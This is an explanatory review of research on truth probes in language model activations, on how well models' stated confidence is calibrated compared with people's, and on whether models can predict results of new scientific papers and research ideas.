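Models sometimes encode more about truth than they state, but usually not much more. Researchers have often found that a probe can read the right answer from a model's activations when the model gives the wrong one, and many have concluded that models encode more than they state. The apparent gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's depends on how researchers measure the model's answers. With a good measure, most of the gap disappears, though there are exceptions. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models.

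### How to find a truth direction

The simplest truth probe needs only averages. A researcher collects statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". The model reads each statement, and the researcher records its activations in one layer at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. The researcher then averages the activations for the true statements and for the false ones, and subtracts:

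truth direction = average(true) − average(false)

The researcher scores a new statement by multiplying each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products, a calculation called projection. A high score means that the statement's activations resemble those of the true statements.

Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1). The average true statement scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the average false one scores 0, so a sensible cut-off is 2.5. A new statement with activations (4, 2) scores 6, so the probe classes it as true. Li and Kim's probes for grammatical errors, described above, work the same way.

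The meaning of the direction depends on which activations the researcher subtracts. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built directions from 50 school science questions. When they subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones, the direction picked the right answer from four options 45 to 67 per cent of the time in three small models. When they subtracted the activations for the question without an answer, it was right only 26 to 35 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. That direction mostly showed whether the question came with an answer, right or wrong.

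Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023) found a way to do without labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They used the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their probe gives a probability p to the statement and q to its negation, and training makes this penalty as small as possible:

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also have a penalty of 0.01, so the method sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. Other properties besides truth also reverse when a statement is negated. If most people would agree with a statement, most would disagree with its negation, so a probe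 for popular opinion could have an equally low penalty.

### Does one direction work for every kind of statement?

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent truth along a direction, and that a direction found with one kind of statement also works on others. This transfer is the main argument for a general representation of truth, because a probe that had only learned which cities are in which countries couldn't judge translations from Spanish.

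A probe might still succeed by picking up on wording rather than truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this by training ordinary classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the same statements, without a language model. On most sets of statements these classifiers were close to chance. But they were right 99 per cent of the time on statements that one number is larger than another, and 97 per cent on statements that one is smaller. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than", for example, is nearly always true. A probe's success within either set is therefore little evidence that it detects truth.

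Transfer between sets is a better test. The table compares the accuracy of Garg's classifiers and the original probes on two sizes of Llama 2, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
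| Cities | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg also calculates the share of the possible improvement over wording that a probe achieves. For the first row, this is (0.97 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent. Wording can't explain this result, because what the classifiers learned from numbers didn't help them with Spanish.

In the last row, the 13B model's probe was wrong 93 per cent of the time, probably because it had learned the size of the first number, or something close to it. A large first number makes a "larger than" statement more likely to be true and a "smaller than" statement more likely to be false. Training on both kinds of statement makes this cue useless, which may be why the probes in the first two rows transferred so well. The models seem to have a signal for truth that works across subjects, but researchers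 need contrasting statements to isolate it.

Negation causes a similar problem. In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that models represent truth with two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a statement is negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on their work and adds that a single direction performs worse relative to a full probe when the model knows fewer of the facts.

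Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that how well a probe handles negation depends on the layer. In a version of Llama 3.1 with 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it classified nearly all negated statements wrongly. These layers seem to represent that Paris and France belong together without taking account of "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, where the two directions were about equally strong, so the model may have been only partway through combining the fact with the negation at that layer.

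The direction also depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues tested statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of five cities had an AUROC of 0.82 on new lists of five. One trained on lists of two, which the model can check without really counting, scored only 0.57 on lists of five. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction than for the shorter ones. Similarly, probes did well on arithmetic statements with one operation and much worse on those with two or three. Harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the decline.

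Even adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one. The question also helped some probes generalize. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to facts when the question was absent, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when it was included.

Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, were nearly at right angles in most models. They conclude that models represent correctness separately for different tasks. The angles are weak evidence for this, because directions estimated from a few dozen examples contain so much random error that even two estimates of the same direction look different. In one small Qwen model, the science and biology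 directions were nearly at right angles, yet the science direction improved accuracy on biology questions by 20 points over a simple baseline. The direction learned from biology questions brought no improvement. The two subjects probably share a signal that the biology examples were too few or too ambiguous to reveal.

### Comparing the probe with the answer

To show that a model knows more than it states, a researcher has to measure both. *Inside-Out* (2025) proposes defining knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. A researcher can score all the plausible answers to a question using the model's activations, then using its token probabilities, and compare how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report that this comparison revealed 40 per cent more knowledge inside the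 models than their outputs showed.

Villuri and colleagues then looked for the point at which the knowledge is lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time and was right on half the problems, because half the conclusions were valid. However, a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

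Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the model's output probabilities. The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", so it always answered "yes", but the margin was larger when the conclusion was valid. This margin distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. In signal detection theory, this is good sensitivity with an extreme response bias. Requiring a larger margin for a "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent without using the model's activations. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

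The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50% | 93% | 85% |
| AUROC of yes–no margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle one's mainly because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". A researcher who counted only written answers would have thought the 8B model held much more information about truth internally than its answers showed.

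Part of the probe's success also did not depend on logic. Without the premises, a probe on the smallest model still had an AUROC of 0.82, because many invalid conclusions were implausible on their own.

The choice of measure also matters for Armstrong and colleagues' results. They measured five models' judgement by cloze scoring, which calculates how probable the text of each answer is after the question. On science questions, the direction was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than cloze scoring. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, cloze scoring was right 48 per cent of the time and the direction 80 per cent. The researchers conclude that the models' activations contain more information about correctness than their outputs reflect.

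But cloze scoring depends on how an answer is worded, a problem that lettered options avoid. Part of the 32-point gap may therefore reflect the scoring method rather than hidden knowledge. Villuri and colleagues used one-word answers, which also largely avoid the problem, and the probe then had only a small advantage in the larger models.

Armstrong and colleagues found the largest gap on TruthfulQA. Cloze scoring was right 29 to 40 per cent of the time, and a direction built from 50 of the test's questions was right 72 to 81 per cent of the time. This could be hidden knowledge, since a model may internally distinguish a misconception from the truth and still give the misconception the highest probability. But a direction built from science questions improved on cloze scoring by only 5 to 13 points in three of the models, so most of the gain depended on examples from TruthfulQA. The true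 answers in TruthfulQA often deny a popular belief, so a direction built from them may have learned to favour denials. A wording-only baseline like Garg's would help settle this.

### When the answer really does fall short

Negation is the clearest case of a model failing to use what its activations contain. In all six base models that Laubrock tested, the probe reached the highest possible d′, 4.54, on negated statements about geography. But the answers of one of these models, OLMo 2, had a d′ of only 0.80, and those of another, Apertus, had a d′ of −0.88, which means Apertus leaned towards "true" more strongly for false statements than for true ones. Response bias can't explain a negative d′, because bias affects true and false statements alike.

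Training the models on example dialogues raised these values to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus. Laubrock then copied activations from the trained models into the base models, halfway through the network and only at the positions after the statement. Both base models then answered about as well as the trained ones. The base models' later layers could evidently produce the right answer, but had not been receiving the information in a usable form. In OLMo 2, training had also changed how the model represented the statement itself.

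In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced errors on questions with negation to late-layer components that favour simple shortcuts. Accuracy rose sharply when they disabled these components, so other parts of the model must have been processing the negation correctly. Such interventions give stronger evidence than probes because they show that the model can use the information to answer.

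On ordinary statements about a wide range of facts, the gap was much smaller. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79, compared with 2.15 for the probe. Laubrock concludes that further training helps when a model's answers don't reflect the information it represents, but does little when the model hasn't learned the fact.

### Can a probe catch a model's mistakes?

A probe that detected wrong answers would be useful even if it added only a little to what the output already shows. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a probe adds. They first predicted errors from everything they could observe without looking at activations, including the question, the wording of the answer, its token probabilities and the model's other attempts. They then added a probe and compared the AUROC with and without it.

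In one task, Qwen and Llama had to name the official code for a type of cyberattack or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if the code didn't exist. The probe raised the AUROC for predicting errors by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was hardly any room for improvement, because the code alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the probe raised the AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of its response.

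When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of checking them, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted errors at least as well as a probe of the models' activations. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

A probe may also succeed by recognising hard questions. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations early in a model's reasoning add little to a baseline that includes the question's difficulty. But they still help to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, where difficulty is constant.

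How much a probe helps varies widely between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, predicted, before a model had written anything, whether it would answer correctly. On two sets of trivia questions, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points more accurate than the best prediction from the question alone, two to six times the gain for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei points out that the developers of Llama 3 trained it to decline questions it tended to get wrong, which may have strengthened the signal. The baseline didn't include the probabilities of the model's answers, so some of Llama's signal may also be available without a probe.

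### Is it truth that a probe detects?

In *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an early kind of truth probe failed on negated statements. They argued that even a successful probe might be tracking something that only correlates with truth. Kazei makes the related objection that whether an answer is correct depends on how it relates to the world, and that a model need not represent that relation.

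The sentence "The capital of Kazakhstan is called Astana" became false in 2019, when the government renamed the city Nur-Sultan, and true again in 2022, when the old name returned. A model whose training ended in 2018 would have had the same activations for it throughout, so a probe reading them could not have detected whether the sentence was true at the time. At most, the probe could have detected whether the model's training supported the sentence.

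The same holds for people, whose brains don't change when a distant government renames a city. We still say that people have beliefs about the world, which can be false. The objection therefore shows that "truth direction" is a misleading name, but not that models lack beliefs. The direction might reflect what the model treats as true, or what it predicts most writers would accept.

To tell whether a probe detects truth or accepted opinion, researchers need statements on which the two differ, and the usual tests contain few. Nearly everyone who writes about Paris agrees that it is in France, so a probe for accepted opinion would do as well on the statements about cities as a probe for truth. It would also give a high score to the false claim that camels store water in their humps, if the model had learned that most people accept it.

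## How well calibrated are models, compared with people?

Language models, like people, are usually too sure of their answers. When both have answered the same questions, neither has been consistently better calibrated, and the results vary by task and model. Most of these direct comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, to state the probability that an answer was right. The models' average confidence was 88 per cent, but only 79 per cent of the answers were right. The averages for each set of questions were:

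| Question set | Task | Confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions with four options | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | 84% | 59% |
| HaluEval | Rating ready-made answers | 69% | 52% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |

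Weighting these sets by their number of questions gives 81 and 72 per cent. Both are lower than the overall figures, but the gap is still nine points.

The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles and underconfident on the science and reading questions, so they showed the same hard-easy effect as people. Their overconfidence may disappear only at a higher accuracy than people's does. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, people's overconfidence disappeared when they got about 80 per cent right, but the models got 82 per cent of the trivia right and were still ten points overconfident. The comparison is rough because the questions were different.

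A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so the average for all 11 models on the logic puzzles hides a large difference between two groups. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, solved 95 to 97 per cent of the puzzles, and their average confidence was 94 per cent. The other seven solved 37 per cent, with an average confidence of 78 per cent.

Unlike the other sets, HaluEval measures how models judge answers they did not write. The researchers showed the models each answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. The average rating was 69 per cent, but only 52 per cent of the answers were correct. This difference is a response bias towards "true", though Michael and colleagues call it overconfidence. The bias varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4's average rating was 96 per cent, and o3's was 54 per cent.

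### A test where the true probability is known

Most tests of calibration show only whether each answer was right, so researchers have to average over many answers to estimate accuracy. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval so that they could calculate the chance of being right for each answer. The model learns, for example, that an American man has reached the age of 25. It guesses how old he will be when he dies, and states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables then give the true probability:

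chance of being right = Σ S(i) × q(i)

The sum runs over every age i in the range. S(i) is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that somebody who reaches that age dies before the next birthday. Suppose a woman is 110, and half the people alive at each age die before their next birthday. A guess that she will die at 111, give or take a year, covers the ages 110, 111 and 112, so it has an 87.5 per cent chance of being right (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125).

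When the models' guesses about how long people live had to be within one year, their average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the true probability of being right was only 9.6 per cent. When the guesses had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5 per cent and the true probability was 92.0 per cent. Their confidence changed too little with the width of the range. The guesses themselves were good, with an average 53 per cent chance of being right, compared with 56.8 per cent for the best possible guesses.

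Models differed greatly in how much they adjusted their confidence for difficulty. Michael and colleagues calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A model that ignored difficulty would have a slope of about 1, because its confidence would stay the same while its accuracy fell. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, from early 2024, and 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025.

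Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. The slope averaged 0.17 in the five reasoning models and 0.73 in the other six. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the others.

Some of the reasoning models had probably memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the answers for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71 per cent of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But it found almost none in those from the two Claude reasoning models, whose slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33, so memorisation doesn't explain the whole advantage. Reasoning may not explain it either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers put in the non-reasoning group, had a slope of 0.19.

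*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, by Xu, Wen and colleagues, compared three models from 2024 with the pattern known from people, but didn't include human participants. It found that the models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. The models' confidence also changed in stereotyped ways when the researchers told them to answer as an expert or a layman, or as somebody of a particular race, gender or age.

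### People and models on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) gave people and chatbots the same five tasks between late 2023 and March 2025. Both groups predicted the results of American football games and the winners of the Oscars, guessed what sketches showed, and took two quizzes. The general quiz had questions that are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The other was about life at an unnamed university.

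The models were sometimes more overconfident than people. People predicted 60.6 per cent of the football games correctly and estimated that they had got 58.7 per cent right. GPT-3.5 got 66.4 per cent right and estimated 67.1 per cent, while Google's Bard got 56.7 per cent right and estimated 65.7 per cent.

In the last three tasks, participants estimated their total score before and after the main round. The table shows the average error of the estimates made before the round, then of those made after.

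| | Sketches (out of 20) | General quiz (out of 22) | University quiz (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95, then 2.36 | 3.51, then 3.72 | 4.84, then 4.28 |
| GPT-4 (sketches), GPT-4o (quizzes) | 1.47, then 3.67 | 3.39, then 3.42 | 6.39, then 6.62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash (university quiz) | 9.10, then 13.47 | 4.94, then 6.65 | 1.57, then 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 (university quiz) | – | 2.15, then 1.44 | 1.08, then 1.50 |
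| Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | 2.50, then 2.07 | 3.98, then 3.64 |

The most striking failure was on the sketches. Gemini predicted that it would recognise ten out of 20, but it recognised fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated that it had recognised 14.

Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn about their own performance by doing a task and that models mostly don't, but the evidence about people is mixed. People's estimates clearly improved only for the sketches. The improvement on the university quiz was not statistically reliable, and their estimates did not improve on the general quiz. Claude Haiku's estimates improved on both quizzes.

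A small error also doesn't prove that a person or chatbot knows how well they did. Given the spread of people's scores, somebody who always predicted 11 out of 22 on the general quiz would have been off by about 1.8 questions, half of people's actual error. Different people made very different estimates, while repeated runs of the same chatbot gave similar ones, so a chatbot could do well just because its usual estimate was close to its usual score.

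On the general quiz, confidence did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.50 for people and between 0.57 and 0.65 for three of the four models. People got only about half of these two-option questions right, so they were mostly guessing, and confidence can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. On the sketches, where people knew more, their AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for Gemini. On the university quiz, neither people nor any model had an AUROC above 0.58.

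Experienced quiz players may be better calibrated than models of the GPT-4 period. For *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held live matches between 17 human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B). A moderator read out clues that gradually got easier, and either side could interrupt with an answer, so players had to judge when they were sure enough. In a separate test, 15 players and the models guessed after every clue. On most questions, people with the right answer were willing to interrupt more than half the time, and models less than 45 per cent of the time. People were also usually less willing than models to interrupt with a wrong answer. Sung and colleagues conclude that people were less accurate than the models but better calibrated.

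The questions put the models at a disadvantage. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked, and their instructions encouraged them to write clues that made it confidently wrong. Quizzes full of exceptions similarly make people look overconfident. The researchers also decided when the models would interrupt, by setting a threshold for their token probabilities using older questions that weren't written to mislead models. Even so, in every subject GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong interruptions than people did.

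Sung and colleagues also introduce a calibration score for models, but it rewards exaggeration. At each clue, a model gains its stated confidence c if its guess is right and loses c if it is wrong. If its chance of being right is p, its expected gain is

p × c − (1 − p) × c = (2p − 1) × c

A model that is more likely to be right than wrong scores best by reporting full confidence. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, for example, it scores higher by reporting 100 per cent confidence than by reporting 60. The full score gives more weight to clues that few people have solved, but it still rewards overconfidence.

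More recent models came close to the human volunteer in *Confidence Bench*, for which ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models released between 2025 and early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, just ahead of the volunteer's 0.105. Claude answered 76 per cent of the questions correctly, so its base uncertainty was 0.182. Its confidence ratings reduced this by 0.079, about twice Gemini's reduction but less than the volunteer's.

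The volunteer also had the lowest ECE, at 0.053, compared with 0.069 for Claude and 0.086 for Gemini. Internet access may have improved the volunteer's calibration as well as their accuracy, because someone who has just found an answer online has good reason to be sure of it.

Newer models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an ECE of 0.344, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Some questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. On these, the stronger models gave their answers 25 per cent confidence, the chance of picking the right option at random. They were right more often than that, probably because some options were more plausible than others.

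### Models released since mid-2026

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) shows that a leading model can still be badly overconfident. In its tests, models working as agents reported how sure they were of their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about 98 per cent, but it was right about 82 per cent of the time. It reported at least 90 per cent confidence in nearly every answer. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated under ordinary conditions and slightly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

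The gap was much larger on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. The researchers set aside 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model estimated its chance of success at 61.7 per cent on average, but it settled only nine, or 10.3 per cent.

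| Stated chance | 50–59% | 60–69% | 70–79% | 80–89% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 42 | 19 | 17 | 8 | 1 |
| Settled | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The model's ratings had a Brier score of 0.351, much worse than the 0.093 it would have scored by giving every conjecture a 10 per cent chance. The ratings still helped to predict which conjectures it would settle, with an AUROC of 0.714. This figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and five of them came from two groups of closely related problems.

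The way the model chose the conjectures probably makes it look more overconfident than it is. If its estimates contain random errors, a list of problems that it rates above 50 per cent will include many that it has overrated, just as Anna's impressions of 90 per cent in the earlier example were always too high. It might have made better forecasts for problems that somebody else had picked. Khaitan and colleagues also found that the model repeatedly mistook a promising way to simplify a problem for a full proof. They didn't ask mathematicians to forecast the same conjectures, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

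### What does stated confidence measure?

Studies reach different conclusions about whether models' confidence tracks their accuracy. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) suggests that one reason is the different ways the studies measure confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models from 2024 and earlier consistently stated more than 80 per cent confidence, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were more often above 80 per cent for right answers than for wrong ones.

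Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC that was higher by 0.16 on average. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two.

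This alone doesn't show that stated confidence is about something other than correctness. Suppose somebody takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50 per cent. The forecast predicts perfectly whether they will take an umbrella and only roughly whether it will rain, but it is still a forecast of rain.

Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was right (0.49). Kumaran takes this as evidence of a separate signal of commitment, but mistakes about which answer is correct would have the same effect. A person who wrongly thinks an answer is correct will state high confidence and also stand by the answer, which links confidence to the choice but not to the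 truth. The results show that something unrelated to correctness affects both a model's confidence and its choice, but not that the stated confidence estimates anything other than correctness.

It is unclear what this signal is, but it exists before the model has to choose. In Gemma 4, a probe that read the activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of about 0.94, but it predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed the model's choices.

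Token probabilities predicted accuracy better than stated confidence in the four models without reasoning, but stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons in the reasoning models. The two measures can also complement each other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), each helped predict when four models would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other.

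Stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models from 2024 and 2025 by showing them a multiple-choice question with an answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The models' confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on the measure. For GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, the difference was 8 to 22 points. A tendency to please the user should, on its own, have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

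In this experiment, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, including the three wrong ones. A model that is usually right has some reason to trust an answer it chose itself, but no reason to be more confident in all four options. The models' confidence in the four should have added up to 100 per cent, but it added up to between 135 and 243 per cent when the options came from the user, and between 198 and 315 per cent when they appeared to be the model's own.

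Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend showing a model its answer as if the user had written it before asking how confident it is. Doing so reduced calibration error on average in all their tests, including ones without ready-made options. It might also have reduced the bias towards "true" on HaluEval, because the instructions there told the models that the ready-made answers were their own.

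## Can people or models pick out true claims that they could not have remembered?

When a person or model answers a trivia question correctly, it is hard to know whether they judged the claim or remembered it. A model may have seen the answer in thousands of texts. The clearest test of whether they can recognize true claims therefore uses claims they cannot have read about, such as those about the results of new experiments or future events. Both people and models do better than chance on many such claims, but some of their success may come from cues that have little to do with truth.

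A claim is new to a model only if the answer appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date on which its training text ends. Newer models have later cutoffs, so tests go out of date. According to *BioStudyBench* (2026), the cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5 is June 2026, so papers from 2023 can no longer provide a clean test of it. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve this, because models still use the later knowledge. *InquiTree* (2026) found that all but one of the models it tested did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. This suggests that memory had helped them with the older papers, though the newer ones may also have been harder.

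### Findings in new papers

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, introduced a test called BrainBench. The task is to pick the real abstract (a paper's short summary) from two versions. The test uses 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists changed the result in a copy of each, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases", but left the background and methods alone.

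The researchers didn't ask the models for an answer. They calculated each version's perplexity, which is string probability corrected for length and turned upside down:

perplexity = exp(−log P(text) ÷ number of tokens)

A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, as in the grammar tests with minimal pairs.

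The 15 models were right 81.4 per cent of the time on average, and 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4 per cent of the time. Among answers from people who rated their expertise on the abstract in the top fifth, 66.2 per cent were right. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, and base models beat their chat versions by about three points.

Luo and colleagues describe both people and models as calibrated because accuracy rose with confidence in both. But they measured a model's confidence as the difference in perplexity between the two versions, which isn't a probability. The result shows only that the models were right more often when this difference was larger.

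People and models found different abstracts difficult. An abstract's difficulty for people had a correlation of only 0.15 with its difficulty for a model, compared with 0.75 between two models. This difference makes it useful to combine human and model judgments. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combined them on 100 further test cases written by GPT-4, and the combination did better than either alone.

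Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. They compared each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A text that is hard to compress but that the model predicts well has probably been memorised. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. This check is weak, because it failed to distinguish articles that some models had certainly trained on from articles they hadn't. Two other results are stronger evidence against memorisation. Abstracts from early 2023 were more likely to have circulated as preprints before the cutoff, but models did no better on them than on later ones. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch, without preprints or any of the test abstracts, also beat the neuroscientists.

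The models might instead have detected awkward wording where somebody had edited the abstract. If so, the edited sentences alone should have been enough, but the models did much worse when they were given only those sentences, so they must have used the rest of the abstract.

A subtler cue remains, because authors write an abstract after they know the result and choose background that leads up to it. An abstract that opens by explaining why sleep should strengthen memory will usually report that it did. A model that has learned how the parts of an abstract fit together could often pick the real one while knowing little about the brain. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench. This would make sense if the models rely on how well the parts fit together, since the parts fit in either direction, but models could also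 learn neuroscience from reversed text.

Models have done less well in later tests. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had experts turn papers published after March 2025 into 405 questions about the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or an explanation. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were right between 14 and 26 per cent of the time, and a separate group of human experts was right about 20 per cent of the time.

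The experts were much better at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on the outcomes they thought least predictable to about 80 per cent on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which predictions to rely on. The models in BrainBench were better at recognising which of their answers were likely to be right, perhaps because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities instead of asking the models to state it.

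*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances that appeared after the models' training cutoffs. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, the models were right 45 to 53 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When they chose which of four approaches would solve a problem, they were right 43 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.4, which scored highest on the second task, was right 49 per cent of the time on the first.

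The yes-or-no questions are probably a poor test of a sense of truth. GPT-5.4 scored only about 50 per cent even on advances from before its cutoff, which it could have read about. Its answers to one question may show why. GPT-5.4 said "no" when asked about a new kind of drug that would strengthen the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl in mice without adding to certain side effects. It reasoned that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline, and it said "yes" to a false version with fewer details. This reasoning is normally sound, because most narrow predictions fail, but Wu and colleagues took their predictions from papers that did appear. The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because one of the options must be right. However, the wrong options were invented, and a model may be able to recognise them by their wording.

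### Which research idea will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models can predict which of two AI research ideas will perform better. They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers and described them without the results. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for papers from before its cutoff. On 1,585 new pairs, the system picked the better idea 77 per cent of the time.

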